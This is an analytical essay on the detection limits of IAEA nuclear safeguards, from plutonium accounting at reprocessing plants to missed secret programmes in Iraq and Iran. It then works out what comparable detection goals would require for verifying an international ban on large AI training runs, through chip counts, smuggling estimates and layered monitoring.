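Sampling works when plutonium sits in separate cans, because each can should contain what its label states. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid to separate the plutonium, which moves through tanks and pipes as a liquid and leaves as a powder. The operator has to measure this plutonium because it can't be counted, and every measurement has an error.

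At intervals the operator measures everything in the plant and compares the total with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + material in − material out) − closing stock

For example, a plant might start the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receive 8,000 kg in used fuel, and send out 7,950 kg in products and waste. According to its books, it should then hold 250 kg. If the operator finds only 230 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 20 kg. Some of that may be stuck to the insides of pipes, where operators can only estimate it until they dismantle the plant. The rest may be measurement error, or somebody may have taken it. A negative MUF, an apparent gain of plutonium, is also normal.

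The IAEA publishes the errors it expects well-run plants to achieve, which it established in the 1970s from operating experience. Each is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely results scatter around the true value, given as a percentage of the material involved. The expected error is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.3% for making uranium fuel, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for reprocessing plutonium.

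A measurement uncertainty of 1% is good by chemical standards, but a large plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so the standard deviation of its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if no plutonium is diverted, the MUF will differ from zero by more than 80 kg in about one year in three.

Inspectors must choose a level of material unaccounted for (MUF) at which to raise an alarm. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, the level has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or about 132 kg. But if a state diverts 132 kg, measurement errors will push the MUF below the alarm level half the time. The chance of an alarm reaches 95% only if the state diverts another 1.645 standard deviations, for a total of about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

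| Plutonium diverted over the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 264 kg | 33 | 95% |

The second row is the most important because it covers the event safeguards exist to detect, the diversion of enough plutonium for a bomb. At a plant of this size, such a diversion raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to 6%, so the yearly accounts give almost no information about whether it happened.

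Lowering the false alarm rate makes it harder to detect missing material. The IAEA set the rate at 5% or less in 2001 and gave 1% as an example in 2022. It keeps the rate low because inspectors have to investigate every alarm, and each one casts suspicion on a state that may have done nothing. At a 1% rate, a state could take about 318 kg before detection became 95% likely.

More accurate measurement would help, but detecting a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence would require a measurement error of about 0.03%, roughly 33 times smaller than the IAEA's 1% standard. Another remedy is to do the accounting every month. A month's plutonium is about 667 kg, so a 1% error is 6.7 kg, and inspectors could be 95% sure of noticing a sudden loss of about 22 kg. That is much better, but still nearly three significant quantities.

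Monthly accounts help less against a slow diversion. If a state took 670 grams a month, each loss would be well within the measurement error, so inspectors would have to add up the twelve monthly results. Whether this helps depends on the kind of error. Real plants have both random errors, which partly cancel out, and systematic errors, like those of a scale that always reads slightly high, which do not. If all the errors were random, the standard deviation for the year would fall to 23 kg, and inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of about 76 kg. If all were systematic, the loss would again have to be 264 kg for the same chance of detection.

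Uranium fuel plants are easier to safeguard. A plant that handled 1,000 tonnes of 4% enriched uranium a year would process 40 tonnes of uranium-235. With a measurement error of 0.3%, a state could take nearly 400 kg of uranium-235 before detection was 95% likely. That is about five significant quantities, and the state would still have to enrich the uranium further.

These results are not new. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* cites a "seminal" 1990 paper on the problem by Marvin Miller of MIT, published by the Nuclear Control Institute. Miller asked whether IAEA safeguards on plants that handle material in bulk were effective, and he traced their weaknesses to both technical and political obstacles.

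INFCIRC/153 makes accounting the fundamental measure, with seals, cameras and physical barriers as important additions. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the inspection ceiling is about 2,680 person-days, enough for seven inspectors every day of the year. They can watch important operations as they happen, and a state that wanted to remove plutonium would have to get it past them. Their presence is probably a much better safeguard than the MUF, but nobody can say how much better. In the 2001 edition, the IAEA said it could quantify the detection probability of checks that involve accounting, but gave no figure for cameras and seals. The 90% people quote as the IAEA standard comes from sampling items, so it would be a mistake to assume that it applies throughout a large reprocessing plant.

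### Who chose the numbers

The IAEA settled most of these figures in the 1970s, with advice from its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of experts from member states. In 2004 the group found the rules for applying the goals at each plant "basically sound", according to the article that describes Miller's paper.

The probabilities aren't based on what a state would gain by cheating. The IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and expects only that it will increase as inspectors become better able to detect cheating. Under the earlier comparison of gain and loss, if detection is timely, a 90% chance of detection deters cheating when the gain is up to nine times the loss. A 50% chance deters it when the gain is no larger than the loss, and a 20% chance when the gain is up to a quarter of the loss. Only the 90% level looks adequate to deter a state from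 building its first bomb.

The 8 kg figure for plutonium has drawn the most criticism. The bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kg, and critics have argued since the 1990s that the IAEA's significant quantities are too high because a competent designer needs much less. The IAEA's partial answer is that its figure is the amount a state would have to remove, including what it would lose while making the weapon, rather than the amount in the finished weapon. Those losses might account for a gap of 2 kg, but they would not justify 8 kg if a state could make a weapon with 3 or 4 kg.

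Lowering the figure would affect the store and the reprocessing plant differently. If it were 4 kg, the diverter in the store of 100 cans would need to take only two, and inspectors would have to check 69 cans instead of 44 for a 90% chance of detection. At the reprocessing plant, accounting would still fail to meet the goal, but 264 kg would now count as enough for 66 bombs. The IAEA can therefore meet a stricter goal for items by sending more inspectors, but it cannot meet even its current goal for bulk material by accounting alone.

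Critics also object that the goal applies to one accounting area at a time, which might be only part of a plant. If a state took 4 kg from each of two areas, inspectors could fail to detect it and still meet the goal in both. Under the 2001 rules, inspectors coordinated some checks across a whole country, such as simultaneous visits, but success was still judged mainly plant by plant.

### From one rule for everyone to a plan for each state

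Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) divide the history of safeguards into four stages: early development, adaptation to the NPT up to 1991, "integrated" safeguards and today's "State-level" approach. Most of the numbers above date from before integrated safeguards. Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA wrote these numbers into its Safeguards Criteria, which listed what inspectors should check at each type of plant, how often and how thoroughly. The Criteria treated all countries alike, on the premise that the IAEA could never rule out that a state had the means to turn diverted material into a weapon, whatever else it knew about the state.

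This was fair and easy to check, but it sent inspectors where the declared material was. They spent much of their time in countries with many reactors and a long record of openness, and hardly any in a country with little declared material, even if it had a hidden programme. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA began to look at each state's nuclear activities as a whole.

Integrated safeguards came first. If a state had the Additional Protocol in force and the IAEA found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the agency could conclude that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It drew the first such conclusion in 1999. In these states it could relax inspections at some plants and accept longer timeliness goals. The IAEA reasoned that a state with no secret conversion plant could not make bomb parts in a week, so inspectors had more time.

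In 2011 the IAEA began to replace its standard safeguards plans for each type of plant with plans drawn up for each country. It calls this the State-level approach, a term it first used in its report for 2004. Its analysts list the technically plausible routes by which a state could acquire one significant quantity of metal. For example, the state might divert used fuel, separate the plutonium in secret at a declared plant and turn it into metal somewhere else. The analysts then set a target for each step, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of a significant quantity within a certain time. The IAEA gives more attention to steps the state could easily take than to steps it would need years to prepare.

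Tailored plans raise the suspicion that the IAEA will be harder on countries it doesn't like. Its answer is that only six factors may affect a plan:

- the state's type of safeguards agreement and the IAEA's conclusion about it
- its nuclear industry and technical abilities
- the quality of its own accounting system
- whether the IAEA can use certain methods there, such as short-notice visits
- how well the state cooperates
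- the IAEA's experience of working there

The IAEA says that it assesses these factors objectively and that its analysis of routes to a bomb involves no judgement about whether the state intends to take them. A fuller description, from the IAEA (2014), covers states with every type of agreement, including the nuclear powers. Their voluntary agreements give inspectors the much smaller task of detecting the withdrawal of material from facilities the IAEA has selected. The IAEA also insists that the approach gives it no new rights. Even so, several of the factors leave room for argument, and a state's cooperation is harder to measure than its quantity of nuclear material.

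The article on Miller's paper warns against the IAEA pursuing integrated safeguards at the expense of better accounting at declared plants. The two aims need not conflict, but inspectors have limited time, and the reprocessing example shows that the accounting still needs much improvement.

The IAEA has also changed its definition of detection time. In 2001 it meant the maximum time that might pass before inspectors detected a diversion. By 2022 it meant an estimate of the time available to detect one step on a state's route to a bomb, which planners use to decide how often to inspect. The plans that contain each state's targets are internal, so outsiders can read the general method but not the detection probability or delay the IAEA accepts for a particular country. Anyone who wants to borrow definite figures has to take them from the older, uniform rules.

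## What safeguards have missed

The IAEA's numerical detection goals apply to nuclear material that a state has declared. Inspectors use the state's count of the cans in a store to decide how many to open. If a state secretly builds an enrichment plant, inspectors have no count or list from which to draw a sample.

A forbidden training run disguised as inference in a declared data centre would resemble a diversion of declared plutonium. A run in a hidden data centre would resemble a secret enrichment plant, and the IAEA's 90% detection figure would not indicate the chance of finding it.

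Safeguards specialists distinguish between checking that a state's declaration is correct, meaning that everything on it is as described, and checking that it is complete, meaning that nothing has been left out. An inspector who counts 100 cans in a store listed as holding 100 has confirmed that the entry is correct, but has learned nothing about an undeclared store in another province.

The safeguards agreements of the 1970s covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material on paper, but in practice inspectors checked only whether the state's declarations were accurate, not whether they were complete. Baker collects experts' explanations for this. Negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them, and they thought few countries could build everything needed to make bomb material on their own. They also had no good method for finding hidden plants,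 and governments would not have let inspectors roam.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq ran a large secret nuclear weapons programme despite having accepted safeguards. It enriched uranium partly by electromagnetic separation, which uses powerful magnets to separate uranium-235 from heavier atoms. Some of the programme's work took place in buildings next to ones that IAEA inspectors visited. Neither the inspectors nor the intelligence agencies on which the negotiators had relied exposed the programme. It came to light only because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept far more intrusive inspections. Baker judges that Iraq had nearly succeeded in making a bomb.

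Inspectors did much better in North Korea. After its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium. Samples that inspectors took at the declared site showed that it must have separated more. Checking whether the declaration was correct thus produced the first firm evidence that it was incomplete. Tips from other governments also helped the IAEA conclude that the country was probably hiding facilities. But detection did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. It froze its programme from 1994 to 2002, then restarted it, left the NPT and tested a weapon in 2006.

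Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz and heavy-water plant at Arak became public in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington about them. It remains disputed whether the group discovered the sites itself or got the information from an intelligence agency. IAEA inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003, and samples taken that year contained traces of highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. Iran had obtained its centrifuge technology from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan.

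Inspectors therefore found the first firm evidence in one of the three cases, and that was at a declared site. Syria fits the same pattern. Israel bombed a building there in 2007, and several years later the IAEA concluded that it had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor.

### What the Additional Protocol added

After Iraq, the IAEA began to use powers it already had but had not used, such as taking environmental samples and requiring states to submit designs for new plants earlier. The Additional Protocol went further, but each state has to agree to it separately.

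States that accept the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings on a nuclear site. This helps even against a state that lies, because inspectors who find an undeclared centrifuge workshop have evidence of a violation without having to find nuclear material. Inspecting declared sites can also reveal hidden ones. If a store of nuclear waste contains less plutonium than it should, somebody may have taken the rest to a secret plant.

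Inspectors can also visit all these places at 24 hours' notice, with some exceptions. They can ask to go anywhere else in the country, but there they may at first only take environmental samples. These are wipes of walls and equipment, which a laboratory searches for particles of uranium or plutonium that cleaning has missed. If the samples don't settle the matter, inspectors may look around and measure radiation. A state that says it cannot provide access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA at a neighbouring location or by other means.

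Inspection powers matter only after somebody has decided where to look. Baker finds that the IAEA depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to identify suspect sites, and that it has no independent way to find them that is as thorough as its checks at declared sites. If, for example, intelligence agencies have a 50% chance of noticing and reporting a secret plant, and inspectors then have a 90% chance of getting in and confirming it, the overall chance of confirming the plant is 45%. Perfect inspections would raise that only to 50%.

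The IAEA still contributes evidence that intelligence agencies cannot. Particles that an international body has collected and analysed are harder to dismiss than a government's accusation against its rival based on secret intelligence.

The protocol's coverage is also incomplete. States do not generally regard it as an obligation under the NPT, and many have not accepted it. The IAEA does not report that a state without the protocol has no undeclared facilities. Even with the protocol, the evaluation can take years. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force for undeclared material and activities. The backlog was similar the year before the pandemic began, at 62 of 131 states.

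### How much the record proves

Baker found in 2023 that the strongest widely used verification system of each kind has had no known major failure: safeguards with the Additional Protocol; inspections under the INF Treaty, START I and New START; and the sensor network for nuclear tests. Weaker safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, but the weapons programmes involved were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb. As far as is publicly known, no country has acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the NPT.

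Baker describes the Additional Protocol as nearly untested against secret weapons work, and the only known exception is Iran. While Iran was applying the protocol, inspectors sampled three suspected sites, some of which other states had told them about, and found processed uranium at all three. The IAEA has since linked these sites to a programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, so the detection came more than a decade late.

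A system that catches only half of hidden programmes would still have a 50% chance of a perfect record after one attempt. To be 95% confident that a system catches at least 90% of attempts, we would need to see it catch 29 in a row. No nuclear verification system has faced nearly that many.

The older record is longer but hardly more conclusive. Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear-weapon members of the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None got a bomb while it was a member. But if each had a one in five chance of succeeding, there would still be about a 21% chance that all seven failed. Inspectors also weren't responsible for every failure, since a war stopped Iraq and an air strike stopped Syria.

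The record may also omit successful secret weapons programs that were never discovered. Baker thinks there are probably few of these, because a state that wants a bomb to deter its enemies has to let them know about it, and new governments often reveal what old ones hid. Of the ten countries thought to have built nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. These reasons apply less well to AI, because a state could benefit from a secret model for years, in intelligence or research, without telling anyone.

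Baker knows of no state that has attempted to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq came closest. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it started a crash programme to make a bomb from the safeguarded fuel of its research reactors, but the Gulf War cut the programme short. Other states that wanted to cheat have built undeclared plants. Most likely, the checks at declared plants deterred them, though another reason may be that a hidden plant can produce material for more than one bomb. Either way, if inspectors closely monitored declared AI data centres, they should expect cheating to move to undeclared ones.

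### Iran since the strikes

Events in Iran have also shown how quickly the goals for declared material can fail. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. According to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran resolution to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2026), the concerns behind that finding, about the uranium traces at undeclared sites, had by then been unresolved for more than six years. The day after the board's finding, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined.

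The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that before the attacks the IAEA estimated Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA believes over 200 kg of the stock is still at one site, but it cannot check. The 2001 rules set a timeliness goal of one month for such material, but by November 2026 inspectors had been shut out of the bombed sites for 17 months.

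The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many facilities the strikes had not hit. The board then passed a resolution urging Iran to implement safeguards fully, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections of the struck sites would resume (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A new war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more attacks on nuclear facilities. In the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

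That month the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This does not show that Iran diverted anything, but timely detection was supposed to keep a stock of this size from going unverified.

Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day. The attacks prevented the visit, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the declared plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

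In September 2026, more than seven years after concerns about undeclared sites arose, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto Council action, so the Council will probably do nothing. The IAEA's deadlines cover only detection, and neither the board nor the Council has a deadline for deciding what to do.

Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argues that the IAEA cannot demand inspections while it refuses to condemn the strikes, and says that Iran built underground sites because of the threat of attack (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). Iran has its own reasons for making this case, but the incentive he describes is real. It would also apply to data centres, because a rival's air force could target the locations a country declares to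 inspectors.

### Whether hiding will get easier

The chance of finding hidden sites may also change as technology improves. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, built a mathematical model in which AI and other tools, such as 3D printing, help would-be bomb-makers, while better satellites, sensors and data analysis help others detect them.

The model gives each side a score. The ability to detect starts at 50 and the ability to hide at 20, because experts broadly agree that detection is ahead today. Hiding improves smoothly, levelling off at 120, while detection improves in a few jumps, since governments have tended to upgrade it only after a crisis. The difference between the scores sets the chance that a secret programme is caught:

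chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (hiding − detection)))

When the scores are equal the chance is 55%, and it never falls below 10%. Allison and Herzog assume a chance of about 5% each year that a state somewhere in the world begins a secret attempt, and calculate the chance that at least one attempt goes undetected within ten years. "Large early upgrades" means three big improvements in detection, in years 1, 3 and 6. In the last two columns, the rate of attempts can rise as much as fourfold once hiding is far ahead of detection.

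| Time for hiding tools to double in ability | Ordinary upgrades | Large early upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more states tempted | Large early upgrades, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| About 2 years | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early spending on detection helps a lot if tools for hiding nuclear weapons programs improve at a moderate pace, but hardly at all if they improve very fast. In the second case, Allison and Herzog would turn to limiting the tools themselves and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

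The model is meant to organise the problem, not to forecast. Its main results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The hiding score can eventually reach 120, while the detection score stops at 59 with ordinary upgrades and 82 with large ones, so hiding must eventually win. Large upgrades succeed in the top row partly because the hiding score has reached only about 80 when the ten years run out. The likelihood of detection also changes sharply with the gap between the scores, from 89% when hiding is five points behind to 21% when it is five points ahead, and nobody can measure such scores to within ten points.

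The most questionable step is how Allison and Herzog set the formula's steepness. They chose it to match the IAEA's 90% goal for detecting diversions of significant quantities, and took this to imply that about 10% of undeclared enrichment would escape detection. But the 90% comes from opening containers at a known storage site. With the starting scores, the formula also makes detection of a secret programme more than 99.99% likely, which is hard to believe given that inspectors missed Iraq's. Their rate of attempts has a similar weakness, because they check it against the secret programmes uncovered since 1991, which excludes any that were never found.

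### The nonproliferation standard in practice

People who propose holding AI to the nonproliferation standard usually mean a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of one bomb's worth of material, within a month for the most dangerous items. Inspectors have largely met that standard for separate items in declared stores when the state let them in. At large reprocessing plants they cannot meet it through material accounting alone, and in Iran nobody is meeting it now.

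To find hidden sites, IAEA inspectors can ask questions and take samples, but otherwise they must hope that an intelligence agency or exile will tell them where to look. The IAEA's internal plans for each state may include targets for detecting secret steps, but the agency can't measure its chance of meeting them without knowing how many hidden plants it has missed. A treaty on AI that promised a 90% chance of finding a secret data centre would therefore promise more than nuclear inspectors have ever been able to show.

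## What the same goals would require for AI training

An AI agreement would need its own significant quantity, conversion time, timeliness goal and detection probability. Most of these can be calculated once negotiators choose a compute threshold. The examples below start with a ban on training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, then show what changes if the threshold is lower.

### How many chips matter

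The nearest equivalent in AI to a bomb's worth of plutonium is the number of chips that can finish a forbidden run within a set time. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the peak speed of 16 H100s at 15,840 trillion operations per second, or 990 trillion each. Chips work well below their peak during training, partly because they wait for data from each other. If they average 35% of it, the time that 100,000 H100s need for 10^26 FLOP is

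10^26 / (100,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.35) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days

| H100s | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 33 days | 8 hours |
| 10,000 | 11 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 9 years | 33 days |
| 16 | Over 500 years | Nearly 6 years |

These times are rough estimates. If the chips ran at 50% of peak speed, the 33 days would shrink to 23. Newer chips are also faster than H100s, so a treaty would have to count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

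On these figures, 100,000 H100s is a reasonable significant quantity for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, though it is less firm than the 8 kg used for plutonium. Chips can be reused after a training run, unlike the plutonium in a bomb, so a state that hid 100,000 of them could complete about 11 forbidden runs a year. A smaller number of chips can also finish the same run given more time. 10,000 chips would take 11 months if nobody stopped them, whereas one kilogram of plutonium is not enough for a bomb however long its owner waits. A significant quantity for AI therefore has to specify both a number of chips and a period of time.

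The number of chips needed to break the rules also depends on where negotiators draw the line. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above about 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times lower than a limit of 10^26. That reduces the number of chips needed to exceed the limit in 33 days from 100,000 to 1,000. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The draft would also restrict research, since better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same computation.

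The draft would also keep any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect ordinary computer owners. A group that size would take about three weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, but nearly six years to reach the prohibited level, so one unregistered group would not be much of a threat on its own.

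A state might evade the limits by connecting many small groups of chips. The draft forbids this, but inspectors who found one group might not be able to prove that it belonged to a network. In April 2026 MIRI tightened the definition to also cover any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its chips, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimated that the change would nearly double the cost of evasion and force an evader to operate five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulation that extends published experiments to scales nobody has tried, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

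### How soon inspectors would have to notice

The AI equivalent of conversion time is the length of the training run. Just as the IAEA assumes that a state lacks only the nuclear metal, an AI agreement should assume that a state has installed the chips, collected the data and tested the software, and has only the computation left to do. That would take 33 days on 100,000 H100s, compared with a conversion time of seven to ten days for plutonium metal.

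Inspectors would have to detect the run well before it ended. A developer can copy finished weights, and as Daley points out, detection by then comes too late to be a warning. Other governments would also need time to respond. If they took ten days to confirm the evidence and get the run stopped, inspectors would have 23 days to find it. Meeting the IAEA's one-month detection goal would leave only three days for a response.

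Even this may be too generous, because developers save copies of the weights during training in case something breaks. A state that had to stop on day 25 would still have a model trained with three quarters of the planned computation, whereas a state with three quarters of the metal needed for a bomb may be unable to build one.

A state that used fewer chips would take longer to finish a training run, which would give inspectors and intelligence agencies more time to discover it. If they had a 20% chance each month of discovering a hidden run, they would have about a 20% chance of catching the 33-day run before it finished, but a 91% chance of catching a run that took 11 months on 10,000 chips. To have a 90% chance of catching the 33-day run, they would need to be about as likely to discover it in one month as they would otherwise be in 11. The larger site used for the 33-day run would probably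 be easier to notice, though, since its chips alone could draw 70 megawatts, compared with seven at the smaller site.

Before the run, the state also has to obtain chips, house them and supply power, which might take a year or more. If the agreement required governments to declare every large data centre, inspectors who found an undeclared one would have evidence of a violation before any training began, just as they would if they found an undeclared centrifuge workshop. If they detected a violation in time, it would probably be during this preparation.

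Declared chips give much less warning time, because the preparation is legal. A state with five million H100-equivalents in approved data centres could switch all of them to a forbidden run and finish 10^26 FLOP in about 16 hours. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers this kind of breakout in a future where AI systems can rapidly improve their successors. It warns that if detection took several days, that process might already have finished, or the state might have moved the weights elsewhere just before its rivals destroyed the data centres. Monthly inspections are too infrequent to catch a breakout within hours. Large declared sites would need instruments that report continuously, along with limits on how many chips one state could switch over at once.

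### Counting the world's chips

Nuclear accounting starts from an inventory of existing material. Nobody has a complete inventory of AI chips, though researchers can estimate the total. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls. It puts this at roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million.

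An error of 1% in a stock of 20 million chips would hide 200,000, or two significant quantities. If inspectors applied the IAEA's test for material unaccounted for, with a standard deviation of 1% and a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would be 95% sure of raising an alarm only if about 658,000 chips were missing. To detect the loss of 100,000 chips with the same confidence, they would need to reduce the standard deviation to 0.15%. They would need to reduce it to 0.0015%, or about 300 chips worldwide, if the threshold were 10^24 FLOP, where 1,000 chips matter.

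Chips are separate objects with manufacturers' records, so inspectors could in principle count them exactly, as they count cans of nuclear material in storage but cannot do with plutonium in a pipe. It would be harder to establish where all the chips went before the agreement began, because companies resell chips, scrap broken ones and close down, and some buyers lie.

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, is an example of a shortfall. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. Because most of the missing 50,000 would be newer models, Epoch AI estimates that they amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, so a full significant quantity would be missing from one company. There may be an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none of the missing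 processors reached China.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first added up cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each one sold, which gave a median of 700,000. Averaging the two gave 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, or between three and 16 significant quantities.

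The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists have found about 25% of it, but says the true share could be from 10% to 80%. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The 25% assumption is the closest thing anyone has to a detection probability for missing AI chips, and it is far below the IAEA's 90%.

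Two large cases, Megaspeed and an alleged scheme involving employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, also account for almost 90% of the known total in the supply-side list. Smaller flows add up slowly. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about half a year. At that rate, a state would need many centuries to collect 100,000. Inspectors with limited time should therefore look first at the companies that buy tens of thousands.

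Inspection at the point of sale offers limited protection against smuggling because a single visit shows only that the chips were on site that day. One order, for about 2,400 chips, was large enough that Nvidia's staff had to check the installation in person, yet Epoch AI lists it among the smuggled shipments.

Smuggling is an imperfect guide to cheating under a treaty. China never agreed to the American export controls, and selling the chips there is legal, so dealers can advertise. Under a treaty, Chinese customs officers and police would enforce the limits, at least until their government decided to cheat. The smuggled chips are also scattered among many buyers. If a government gathered all 660,000 in one place, they could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in five days, but there is no sign that anyone has done so.

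### Checking what declared chips are doing

Suppose inspectors had a complete list of 20 million chips and a test that showed with certainty whether a chip was taking part in a forbidden run. A run on 100,000 chips would use one chip in 200. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors would need to test 461 chips, chosen at random while the run was under way, for a 90% chance of catching it. If the threshold were 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 chips would be enough for a forbidden run, and inspectors would need to test about 46,000 for the same chance.

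Declared chips are easier to check than plutonium in one respect, because a frontier training run has to use a great many chips at once, while someone diverting plutonium needs to take only four cans out of 100 or 1,000.

The difficulty is the test's accuracy. If the test recognised forbidden work only one time in ten, inspectors would have to test about 4,600 chips instead of 461. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of compliant chips would almost certainly produce at least one false alarm in a round of 461. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in that round to 5% would require a test that wrongly flagged no more than one compliant chip in 9,000.

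No such test exists yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, examines how one might work for rules on using thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would check declared uses by confirming that models came from the computations the developer described and had the required properties. To detect undeclared uses, they would check that all the work in known data centres was accounted for, and that nobody had hidden other data centres or large collections of chips.

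Accounting for all the work done in a known data centre is like accounting for nuclear material at a reprocessing plant. Inspectors would use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing the chips had done, then compare the estimate with the declared work. At a site with a million H100s, a 5% error in the estimate could conceal the work of 50,000 chips, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in 67 days.

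### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose that states combine six methods, which they call layers. In principle, any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, and the others would cover its weak points.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips keep records of their activity for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and old chips may need replacing |
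| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips and check it against declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Instruments measure power use and similar signals, while trusted computers repeat some of the declared work | Some techniques don't exist yet, and the trusted computers need their own site |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
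| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well the staff lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries may find the evidence hard to check |

The layers that depend on people are closest to ready. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and governments have long used interviews and intelligence to check treaties. Baker and colleagues expect these three to provide some assurance with little preparation, but say it is unclear how effective each would be. They think a determined state could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. These technical methods could one day give inspectors a measurable chance of detection, but they aren't ready, and nobody can reliably estimate that chance for the methods that are.

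If each layer catches half of all violations and the layers are independent, the chance that at least one of n layers catches a given violation is 1 − 0.5^n. Three layers give 87.5%, just short of the IAEA's highest level, and four give about 94%. Six layers could reach 90% even if each caught only 32% of violations.

This depends on the layers failing separately, and they may not. A state could staff its covert run with a small, loyal, well-paid team and keep them away from outsiders, which would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence all at once. A spy inside a company that makes components for both chips and taps might compromise both. Neither taps nor sensors can watch chips that disappeared before anyone attached the devices.

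Suppose the state's precautions defeat all the layers at once in 20% of cases, and the layers work independently in the rest. If each layer still catches half of all violations overall, it must catch 62.5% of the remaining cases.

| Number of layers | Chance of detection if independent | Chance if 20% of violations defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 76% |
| 4 | 94% | 78% |
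| 6 | 98% | 80% |

Adding more layers could not raise the last column above 80%. Designers who want a 90% chance should therefore focus less on the number of layers than on what could defeat several at once. A good combination would include at least one layer that depends on people, one that depends on devices and one that finds hidden sites from outside, such as by satellite. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement because they are less robust, but the images could still help if they fail for different reasons than the other layers.

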